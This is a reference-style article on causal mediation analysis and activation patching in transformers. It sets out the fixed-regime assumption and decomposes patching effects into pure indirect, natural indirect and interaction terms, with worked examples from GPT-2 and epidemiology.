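# Causal mediation and tracing in transformers, and the assumption of a fixed computational regime

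## Transformers as causal graphs, and what a fixed computational regime means

Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a *mediator*, and how much takes other routes. An epidemiologist might use it to estimate how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from lowering blood pressure. In research on language models, the prompt is the cause, the model's prediction of the next word is the effect, and the numbers the network computes along the way are the candidate mediators. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the popularity of the approach to a 2020 paper in which Vig and colleagues scored single neurons and attention heads by their causal effect on the output.

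The basic experiment is *activation patching*. Researchers run the model on two different prompts, copy an activation (any intermediate value in the network) from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Repeating this throughout the network gives a map of where the relevant information travels. Using that map to describe how the model normally works assumes that the rest of the network keeps working in the same way while the copied activation is in place.

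### From a prompt to a prediction

The transformer is the network design behind almost all current language models. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. One example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", in which each name is a single token. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, predicts "Mary" as the next word.

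The network first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. From then on, each position has a vector that the layers update, called the *residual stream*. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each consisting of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

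An attention layer consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, 144 in all. A head moves information from one token position to another, and its output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices that determine what the head extracts and how it writes it out. Each $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ places on position $j$, and together these weights form the *attention pattern*. To compute them, the head compares a "query" vector computed at $i$ with a "key" vector computed at each $j$, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. If the attention pattern were fixed, the head would be a linear function of the stream. But the pattern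 is computed from the stream, so a change upstream can alter both what a head moves and which positions it moves information from.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, typically with four times as many neurons as the residual vector has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number and uses a second matrix to bring the result back to the residual vector's size. The simplest nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either active or inactive, and a small change in its input can switch it from one to the other. GPT-2 uses a smooth version of the ReLU, so its neurons can be active to different degrees.

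A normalisation step also rescales the vector to a standard size before each layer reads the stream. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations, reasoning that it folds into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. But that scaling depends on the whole vector, so if one component writes something unusually large, normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream proportionally before later components read it.

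After the last layer and a final normalisation, one more matrix converts the vector at the last position into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### The forward pass as a causal graph

In the formal theory of causation, a model is a set of variables together with a mechanism for each one: a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use a deterministic version, with no probabilities in it, since a neural network needs none. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a minimal case, a network with two hidden stages:

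$$s = f(x), \quad t = g(s), \quad y = k(t).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $s$ and $t$ are the activations of the two stages, and $y$ is the output. The input determines $s$, $t$, and $y$. Randomness enters only through the choice of prompts or afterwards, through sampling the next token from the probabilities.

Intervening on a variable replaces its mechanism with a constant and leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. Setting $s$ to some value $s^*$ gives $t = g(s^*)$ and $y = k(g(s^*))$, regardless of $x$. In code, this means overwriting one array partway through the forward pass. Geiger and colleagues write that, unlike with weather, brains or economies, researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". They can routinely rerun a transformer on the same input with one variable set to its value from another input, whereas an epidemiologist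 cannot repeat a patient's treatment with blood pressure set to exactly what it would have been without the drug and the drug's other effects left in place.

In the chain above, everything passes through $s$ and then through $t$, whereas each block in a transformer adds its output to a shared stream that is available to every later block. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses this structure to unroll a two-layer transformer into a directed graph whose nodes are the input representation, two attention blocks, two MLP blocks and the final readout. One can then alter a single edge, which is what one block passes to one other block.

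No single component is therefore a bottleneck. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that every mediator in a transformer has a *bypass*, a set of routes from input to output that go around it, and that an attention head's bypass includes the other heads in its layer. Patching a head changes one term in a sum, while the other terms still carry information from the host prompt.

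The theory does not specify which parts of the network to treat as nodes. Mueller and colleagues review the options. Whole layers are few and easy to test one by one, but knowing that a layer matters doesn't explain much about how. Heads and single neurons are finer, and still few enough to test them all, but they often respond to several unrelated things. A *direction*, a weighted combination of neurons, often corresponds better to a recognisable concept, but there are infinitely many directions, and finding a useful one usually requires training an extra tool whose weights are not part of the original network. From here on, "component" means a part whose output the network itself computes: a head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

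### Mary, John and the logit difference

Wang and colleagues generated sentences of the Mary-and-John type from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The measure they used most is the *logit difference*,

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}),$$

the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since plenty of other words can follow "gave a drink to".

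Activation patching also needs a second prompt on which the behaviour is absent or different. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace the second "John" with "Mary", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer becomes "John". The run on the original prompt is the *clean run* and the run on the changed prompt is the *corrupted run*. Wang and colleagues change more of the prompt by putting three unrelated names in the three slots, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so that no name is the obvious answer. The choice affects what the experiment can find, because swapping one name keeps the sentence a normal instance of the task and changes only who gave the drink, whereas using three unrelated names also removes the repetition of a name.

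Suppose, for illustration, that the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the swapped one. A researcher runs the swapped prompt, overwrites one head's output with its value from the clean run, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the logit difference rises to −1.75, the patch has recovered a quarter of the gap of 7. Zhang and Nanda report effects on this scale, where 0 is no recovery and 1 is full recovery. A researcher can also patch a corrupted value into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions are not symmetric, because the first tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour and the second tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour.

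Using the logit difference instead of the probability of "Mary" cancels the effect of any head that raises the scores of all names equally, since such a head doesn't help pick Mary over John. The effects of patches also mostly add up in logits, while probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and flattens them elsewhere. Probability can also hide heads that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped runs, the average probability of the original answer was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. They missed one such head in GPT-2 small when they used probability but detected it with the logit difference.

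### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Before patching became common, researchers usually studied a network's internals by *probing*. They recorded activations over many inputs and trained a simple classifier or regression, the probe, to predict some property from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that later parts of the network use it. Mueller and colleagues note that parts of a network often correlate with a concept without mediating it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. This result supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes the refusal, because an earlier layer might encode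 some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, built an example where the two methods clearly disagree. They trained small transformers to extract digits: given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the model must output $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 0$, the answer is 15. The obvious procedure is to compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder modulo $B$. Linear probes seemed to confirm that the models work this way. At the token that holds $D$, the probes recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect prediction.

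Then the researchers patched what the output positions read from that token, using values from a second "donor" prompt. If the output positions were reading the quotient, a donor with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer, but the models kept the original answer 100% of the time. When the donor differed in $D$, the answer switched to the donor's in 99.84% of cases. So although the quotient could be decoded at that position, the answer depended only on the digit position. Part of the explanation may be that the quantities were already substantially decodable in the untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Darade and Thorat limit their conclusion to the route from this one token, since the model may still do something like the division later, at the output positions.

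Interventions therefore provide a kind of evidence that probes cannot. But probes are used on the model's ordinary runs, whereas patching creates a run that the model would never have produced by itself. Joshi and colleagues describe an intervention as replacing a representation while "leaving the remainder of the computation intact", so what a patched run shows about the model's ordinary operation depends on what "intact" means.

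### Three parts of the fixed-regime assumption

Call the *computational regime* of a run the way the network processes its activations on that run: where the heads attend, which units are active, how strongly normalisation rescales the stream, and so which mechanism produces the answer. Reading a patching result as a fact about the untouched model assumes that this regime is fixed in the relevant respects. The assumption has three parts:

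- (a) **Fixed equations.** The weights, and with them the equations of the causal graph, do not change under the intervention.
- (b) **Normal processing.** The downstream network processes the patched value as it would in a natural run, with the same attention patterns, active units and mechanism.
- (c) **A shared mechanism.** One mechanism serves all the prompts over which the researcher averages.

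A transformer's equations stay fixed under an activation intervention by construction, because overwriting an activation does not change any weights. Most sciences have no such guarantee. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls the corresponding property *modularity*, meaning that an intervention can change one mechanism without changing the others, and treats it as foundational to the study of causality. Modularity can easily fail in an economy, where capping a price may change how sellers respond to everything else.

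Even when the equations are the same, the network may not work in the same way on every input, because nonlinear equations can behave quite differently for different inputs. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, illustrates this by adding a vector $v$ to the residual stream at some layer. Every later MLP layer, normalisation step and attention layer then computes a new output from its changed input, so the stream further on need not be its old value plus $v$. Nothing in the architecture guarantees a simple relation between the change going in and the change coming out. According to the note, adding vectors often works well in practice, but this is an empirical finding that researchers have to establish each time.

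A patch must change something downstream to be useful, and such changes are compatible with normal processing. When the second "John" becomes "Mary", some heads should shift their attention to the other name, just as they do when the model runs on the swapped sentence. Processing stops being normal when the later network uses the patched value in a way that occurs in no natural run.

One ReLU unit is enough to show how that happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs a tiny network in which four numbers feed three ReLU units, whose outputs are summed to give a score. A positive score means "class A". The third unit receives the sum of the first two numbers minus the sum of the last two. Each class has two natural states. To turn a class B state into class A, the intervention adds the average difference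 between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| State | Four numbers | Input to third unit | Output of third unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
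| Class B, second state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The third unit is inactive on every natural state. Adding the "class A direction" makes the score positive in both patched states, so the experiment appears to succeed, but for the first class B state the whole score comes from the third unit, which the network never uses to recognise a natural class A state. Moving that patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states makes the unit inactive again and returns the score to zero. The weights stay the same throughout, but the patch activates a pathway that exists in the equations and plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

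Grant and colleagues designed this network by hand, so it proves that such a thing can happen, but not how often. Zhang and Nanda offer some evidence from a real model. On clean Mary-and-John prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the output place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the two names reverses their roles but otherwise preserves the pattern. When they instead added random noise to the embedding of the second "John", the same heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative, but it suggests that the noise both removed information and changed how those heads work. Ablation, which removes a component's normal output, can also change the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over the copying only when the usual heads are ablated.

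The shared-mechanism part concerns a set of prompts, whereas normal processing concerns a single run. If a model answers half of the prompts through one head and half through another, and the head in use contributes 2 units of logit difference on each prompt, then each head scores 1 when averaged over all the prompts. A reader would naturally conclude that both heads contribute on every prompt, when only one does, and this can happen even if every individual patch is done correctly. The possibility is worth taking seriously because *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* identifies four different sparse circuits for a two-layer transformer, each emulating a different statistical predictor. Those circuits belong to separate phases, so they are not evidence of a mixture within one batch of prompts, but they do show that even a tiny architecture has more than one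 way of making its predictions. Joshi and colleagues cite a related problem, in which ablating a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts but the circuit then proves brittle on a different distribution.

"Fixed computational regime" is this reference's label for an assumption that the literature states in other words. Besides modularity, which covers the fixed equations, Vaidvanathan and colleagues discuss a "no-interaction" assumption, under which a component's effect should not depend on what its bypass is carrying. Vig and colleagues made this assumption in 2020. Grant and colleagues write that causal interventions rest on the assumption that the states they create are "realistic for the target model". Joshi and colleagues borrow the term *transportability* from causal inference for the question of when effects measured in one setting carry over to another. Lin and Liu (2026),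 in *Position*, list "pathway exclusivity", the condition that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits. The third ReLU unit violates this condition.

Lin and Liu also checked whether interpretability papers state such assumptions. Of ten papers they picked by hand, none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, six discussed them in part, and four had no explicit discussion. A larger check of 30 papers found no dedicated section either, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so the result is weak evidence about the full texts.

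These formulations overlap, but a patch can satisfy one and violate another. For example, suppose a unit becomes active only when two heads both write to it, and neither does on the corrupted prompt. Patching in the clean output of one head leaves the unit inactive. The resulting state may be realistic, since some natural prompt might activate one head and not the other. But the patch's measured effect is zero, even though the clean run depends on that head.

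## Direct, indirect and interaction effects

When a unit needs input from two heads to activate, patching one head's clean output into the corrupted run has no effect on the unit, but patching that head's corrupted output into the clean run turns the unit off. The head's measured effect is therefore either zero or large, depending on the experiment, and both measurements are correct. Epidemiologists dealt with the same problem decades earlier, and their definitions apply to transformers almost unchanged.

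### Nested counterfactuals

A treatment can affect an outcome by several routes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the old example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so a harmful direct effect comes with a protective indirect one. The *total effect* combines the two, so it varies with how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, even if the pill's biological effects are the same everywhere.

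To separate the routes, we need notation for situations that combine two treatments. Let $a$ be the treatment and $a'$ the comparison, such as no treatment. Let $M(a)$ be the mediator's value under $a$, and $Y(a, m)$ the outcome under $a$ when someone sets the mediator to $m$. The *nested counterfactual* $Y(a, M(a'))$ is then the outcome under $a$ with the mediator set to the value it would have had under $a'$. If the two treatments are the same, setting the mediator changes nothing, so $Y(a, M(a))$ is the ordinary outcome $Y(a)$.

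Pearl's main example is a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and aspirin may change how well the drug works. What Pearl calls the *controlled* direct effect is the difference between treated and untreated patients when everybody is put on the same dose of aspirin. The *natural* direct effect is the difference when each patient stays on whatever aspirin they take without the drug. The two can differ. Suppose a patient uses aspirin only when treated, and the drug helps her only in combination with aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug she takes no aspirin, but her controlled direct effect is not zero if the fixed dose is enough for the drug to work.

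Indirect effects have no controlled version, because no variable can be held constant to switch off a direct route. Pearl instead withholds the drug and gives the patient the aspirin she would have taken on it, comparing $Y(a', M(a))$ with $Y(a')$. Aspirin alone does nothing for this patient, so her indirect effect is zero, like her direct effect. Her total effect is still nonzero, because the drug cures her.

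A little algebra shows where the missing part goes. Let $x$ be 1 with treatment and 0 without, and suppose

$$M = \beta x, \qquad Y = \gamma x + \theta M + \kappa\, x M .$$

Without the last term, the direct effect $\gamma$ and the indirect effect $\beta\theta$ add up to the total effect. With it, the total effect is $\gamma + \beta\theta + \beta\kappa$. The $\beta\kappa$ term appears only when the treatment and the mediator both change, so it can't be assigned to the direct or indirect effect alone. The aspirin patient has $\gamma = \theta = 0$ and $\beta = \kappa = 1$.

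### Why human studies struggle to separate the effects

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same people go through both conditions, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Such a trial gives the outcomes $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ but never $Y(a, M(a'))$. If doctors can also block the mediator, randomising both the exposure and the blocking is enough to separate the effects, provided the exposure and the mediator never interact. When they do interact, this second trial can still estimate how much of the disease caused by the exposure doctors could prevent by controlling the mediator, which is useful but is not an indirect effect.

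The trouble is that a nested counterfactual combines two histories of one person. As Pearl points out, the only way to learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment is to treat her, and then she is no longer an untreated patient. Researchers call such quantities *cross-world*. They cannot observe them for individuals, so they settle for population averages and pay for those with assumptions. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of practice in health studies, lists four:

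1. No unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the outcome.
2. No unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome.
3. No unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the mediator.
4. The treatment does not itself affect any factor that influences both the mediator and the outcome.

The total effect requires only the first assumption, and a controlled direct effect requires the first two. Randomising the treatment satisfies the first and third, but not the second. For example, people with chronic pain may take more aspirin and also recover more slowly, whichever treatment they get. The review equates the fourth with "cross-world independence", the assumption that the mediator's value in one world is unrelated to the outcomes in another. *Mediated probabilities of causation* states that even a randomised experiment cannot enforce a version of this assumption.

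When the assumptions hold, Pearl's average indirect effect reduces to quantities that a study can measure. In the simplest case, with no confounding at all, it is

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a', m]\,\big(P(m \mid a) - P(m \mid a')\big).$$

Suppose that treatment raises the share of patients who take aspirin from 20% to 60%, and that among untreated patients aspirin raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50%. The indirect effect is then $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, or eight percentage points. This is an average over the group, so it could be positive even if aspirin harmed some patients.

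### The four runs of a network

Neither obstacle arises in a transformer. The prompt determines every activation, so no hidden factor can affect both the mediator and the output. Activation patching produces the nested counterfactuals directly, so $Y(a, M(a'))$ can be computed exactly for a single pair of prompts, whereas a medical study needs strong assumptions to estimate its average.

From now on $a$ is the clean prompt, $a'$ is the corrupted prompt and $Y$ is the output measure, usually the logit difference. One mediator and its bypass give four possible runs:

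| Output | Mediator's value | Bypass's value | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(a)$ | clean | clean | ordinary clean run |
| $Y(a', M(a))$ | clean | corrupted | denoising |
| $Y(a, M(a'))$ | corrupted | clean | noising |
| $Y(a')$ | corrupted | corrupted | ordinary corrupted run |

*Denoising* patches a clean value into the corrupted run, and *noising* patches a corrupted value into the clean run. All the effects are differences between these four numbers:

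$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect:}\quad & \mathrm{TE} = Y(a) - Y(a') \\
\text{pure indirect effect:}\quad & \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \\
\text{natural indirect effect:}\quad & \mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \\
\text{pure direct effect:}\quad & \mathrm{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a') \\
\text{interaction:}\quad & \mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')
\end{aligned}
$$

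Denoising therefore measures PIE, the gain from restoring the mediator when everything else is corrupted. Noising measures NIE, the loss from corrupting the mediator when everything else is clean. Subtracting one from the other gives $\mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = \mathrm{INT}$, and adding up the parts gives

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{PDE} + \mathrm{INT}.$$

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove these identities for attention heads and MLP layers. The identities follow from cancelling terms alone, so they hold for any network and any output measure.

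In the earlier illustration, the logit difference was 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the swapped one, and denoising a head raised the swapped figure to −1.75, so PIE is 1.75. Suppose that noising the same head lowers the clean figure from 3.5 to 0.5. Then NIE is 3, PDE is 4 and INT is 1.25, and PIE, PDE and INT add up to the total effect of 7. Splitting the 7 into just two parts, one for the head and one for the bypass, requires a choice about where to include the 1.25, and noising includes it in the head's part.

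"Natural indirect effect" has two meanings in the literature. Pearl uses it for $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, which is PIE here. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$. This reference follows VanderWeele, as do Vaidvanathan and colleagues. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland originally called this second quantity the *total* indirect effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also adopts VanderWeele's definition but notes that Pearl's is mathematically just as possible.

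*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's finer split of the total effect into four parts. It divides the direct effect into a controlled direct effect, with the mediator at a chosen reference level, and a "reference interaction". If the reference level is the mediator's corrupted value, the reference interaction is zero and the split reduces to the three-part equation. VanderWeele calls INT the *mediated interaction*.

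NIE measures a head's necessity and PIE its sufficiency, but both depend on the background prompt, so neither is the effect of the head in isolation. PIE uses the corrupted prompt as its background. If we exchange the labels "clean" and "corrupted" but keep the same output measure, the new PIE is the old NIE with its sign reversed, and INT doesn't change. PIE's dependence on the background is easy to miss because the word "pure" suggests that PIE is the mediator's own contribution and that INT contaminates NIE. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, for example, describe PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the component.

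Because of this symmetry, interactions can cancel in averages. With the Mary-and-John prompts, exchanging the two prompts also exchanges the right and wrong names, so the logit difference changes sign too. Reversing the pair in the example above gives a PIE of 3, an NIE of 1.75 and an INT of −1.25. If a dataset uses every such pair in both directions, its average INT is therefore exactly zero, however large the individual interactions are.

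Ablating a head by setting its output to zero yields $Y(a, 0)$, with the mediator at a level the researcher chose, as in Pearl's controlled effects. Some researchers instead insert the head's average output over many prompts. In general no single prompt produces that average, so, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, the experiment does not define a PIE or INT.

### Additive, AND and OR readouts

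Three simple functions show how much the measurements can differ. Let $m$ be the mediator's contribution and $b$ the bypass's contribution, both equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later part of the network computes the output from $m$ and $b$.

| Readout | $Y(a')$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a)$ | PIE | NIE | PDE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m + b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
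| $\mathrm{ReLU}(m + b - 1)$, an AND gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\min(1, m + b)$, an OR gate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the additive readout, noising and denoising agree, and the mediator's effect is the same whatever the bypass is doing.

The two-head unit from the beginning of this section and Pearl's example of the aspirin patient are both AND gates. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a similar case, originally from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither affects the disease without the other. In an AND gate, the total effect of 1 is entirely interaction. Denoising only the mediator or only the bypass has no effect. Noising either one has an effect of 1, so the two noising effects add up to twice the total.

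With the OR gate, the results of the two experiments are reversed. Either input alone is enough, so corrupting the mediator has no effect while the bypass is clean, and vice versa. Noising therefore gives 0 for each, while denoising gives 1 for each. Because scores for different components can add up to 200% or to 0%, a patching score of, say, 40% of the total effect is not a share in the usual sense. *How to use and interpret activation patching* had already explained the difference between noising and denoising in terms of AND and OR.

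The sign of INT does not identify the kind of gate. In the readout $-\mathrm{ReLU}(m - b)$, for example, the mediator lowers the output unless the bypass prevents it. Denoising the mediator lowers the output from 0 to −1, so PIE is −1, and noising it makes no difference, so NIE is 0. INT is therefore +1, the same as for the AND gate, although the two differ in PIE. The product $m \times b$ matches the AND gate in every column of the table, even though it is a different function for values between 0 and 1.

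INT also depends on the output measure. Suppose the mediator and the bypass each add 2 to the logit difference between two names, starting from 0, so INT is 0 in logits. If these names are the only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 0.50 with neither contribution, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. Measured in probability, PIE is 0.38, NIE is 0.10 and INT is −0.28. The negative INT makes the network look as though it contains a partial OR gate, but it comes entirely from the softmax. This is another reason to use logit differences.

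### When the interaction is zero

The AND gate outputs 0 where $m + b$ is at most 1 and $m + b - 1$ elsewhere, so its graph is two flat pieces joined along a bend. In the table, only the clean run is on the sloping piece. If $m$ and $b$ are instead both 2 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, the four outputs are 1, 2, 2 and 3, so PIE and NIE are both 1 and INT is zero. If both are 0.4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, all four outputs are 0 and INT is again zero. The readout is the same in all three cases, so INT is a property of a component together with a pair of prompts. It appears when the four runs fall on different sides of a bend.

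The same argument works for a whole transformer. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the mediator's clean and corrupted outputs, and $r$ and $r'$ everything that the bypass puts into the residual stream at that point. The stream is their sum. Write $\Psi$ for the rest of the network, from that point to the output measure, and let $\delta_M = h - h'$ and $\delta_B = r - r'$. With $z' = r' + h'$ as the corrupted stream,

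$$\mathrm{INT} = \Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_M) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B) + \Psi(z').$$

A function is *affine* if it is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs, $\Psi(z) = c + w \cdot z$. If one affine formula gives the right output for all four runs, the terms on the right-hand side cancel and INT is zero.

This makes the fixed-regime assumption precise. Suppose that the MLP layers use ReLUs and that, downstream of the patch, all four runs have the same attention patterns, active units and normalisation factors. The rest of the computation then consists only of multiplication by fixed matrices and addition, so $\Psi$ is a single affine function for these runs, and noising and denoising must agree. If they disagree, then the attention patterns, active units or normalisation factors changed between runs, or the output measure is nonlinear.

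The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(m - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - \tfrac12)$, with $m$ and $b$ going from 0 to 1 as before, both units switch on between the corrupted and the clean run, so the regime changes, but INT is zero because each unit reads only one of the two inputs. INT can also be zero because two interactions cancel. A non-zero INT doesn't prove that the patch has pushed the network into an abnormal state. In the AND example, the unit is off in the ordinary corrupted run and on in the ordinary clean run, so both states are normal for it, and the combinations with only one input present may also occur on natural prompts.

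Real models only ever come close to satisfying the condition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that softmax, normalisation and the smooth activation functions in models such as GPT-2 are all *real-analytic*. A function of this kind can't be exactly affine in one region and curved in another, so if $\Psi$ bends anywhere, it has no perfectly flat pieces. What matters is how strongly it curves between the four runs. They prove that

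$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\, \max_{z \in P} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\| .$$

Here $P$ is the parallelogram with the four states at its corners, and $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the slopes of $\Psi$ change. INT is small if changing the prompt barely moves the mediator, if it barely moves the bypass, or if the later layers are nearly affine on $P$. If the corrupted run stays fixed as one corner, halving both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ cuts the bound to a quarter or less.

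Normalisation alone can produce an interaction. For example, the readout $m / \sqrt{1 + m^2 + b^2}$ divides the mediator's contribution by the length of a vector that also contains the bypass. When $m$ and $b$ both go from 0 to 1, PIE is 0.71, NIE is 0.58 and INT is −0.13. The bypass carries no information about the answer here, and changes the mediator's measured effect only by making the vector longer. The size of interactions in trained models has to be measured ("When a component's effect depends on the rest of the network").

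### Recanting witnesses and the residual stream

Pearl's definitions extend from a single mediator to any chosen set of routes. To find the effect along those routes, called a *path-specific effect*, we compute each variable from a mixture of inputs. Inputs that arrive along a chosen route take their values under $a$, and the others keep their values under $a'$.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can reveal such an effect. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and all of these except the headaches affect survival directly. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if each patient's use of antibiotics stayed as it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia must then take two values in the same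 patient, because its direct effect on survival depends on its value with AZT, while the use of antibiotics depends on its value without AZT.

Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, because it would have to respond to the cause along one route but not along the other. It is a variable, other than the original cause, that lies on a chosen route from the cause to the outcome and also has a route to the outcome outside the chosen set. They proved that if there is such a variable, no collection of experiments can determine the path-specific effect. If there is none, and no hidden factor influences two of the variables, experiments can determine it. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

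Their proof uses two populations in which two thirds of people have some symptom without the treatment and one third have it with the treatment. In the first population, the treatment reverses everybody's state, so a third of people get the symptom only with treatment and two thirds only without it. In the second, a third always have the symptom, a third have it only without treatment, and a third never have it. No trial can tell these populations apart, because it observes each person under only one condition. But a path-specific effect with the symptom as a recanting witness depends on the combination of states each person would have with and without treatment, and those combinations differ between the populations.

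*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates mediation analysis without cross-world quantities, so that future randomised trials could test its claims. It proves that this approach and the cross-world approach are closely linked except when there is a recanting witness.

In a transformer, nearly everything upstream of a mediator is one. Layer $\ell$ first computes

$$z_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_i h_i(x_{\ell-1}),$$

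where $x_{\ell-1}$ is the incoming residual stream and the $h_i$ are the heads, with normalisation included. The stream enters this sum twice: once through the heads that read it, and once directly. A head's bypass is therefore the direct copy together with the other heads, and the bypass of the MLP layer that follows is $z_\ell$ itself.

PIE for one head requires the head to receive the stream from the clean run while everything around it carries the stream from the corrupted run, so the stream has to take two values at once. (In the first layer the stream is just the embedding, which counts as a witness only if the cause is the prompt and not the embedding.) This would prevent a human study from identifying the effect, but in a network the researcher can record the head's output in the clean run and insert it into the corrupted one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the result is exactly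 the path-specific effect through the head with its bypass blocked. PDE is the path-specific effect through the bypass with the head blocked. INT has no path of its own, because it arises only where later layers combine the effects of the head and the bypass.

The researcher can compute all this because she can put the network in a state that no patient could be in, where one head has its activation from one prompt and everything beside it has activations from another. The network's equations determine the output exactly, and the identities for PIE, NIE and INT hold however strangely the later layers process such a state.

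## Tracing which internal states carry the effect

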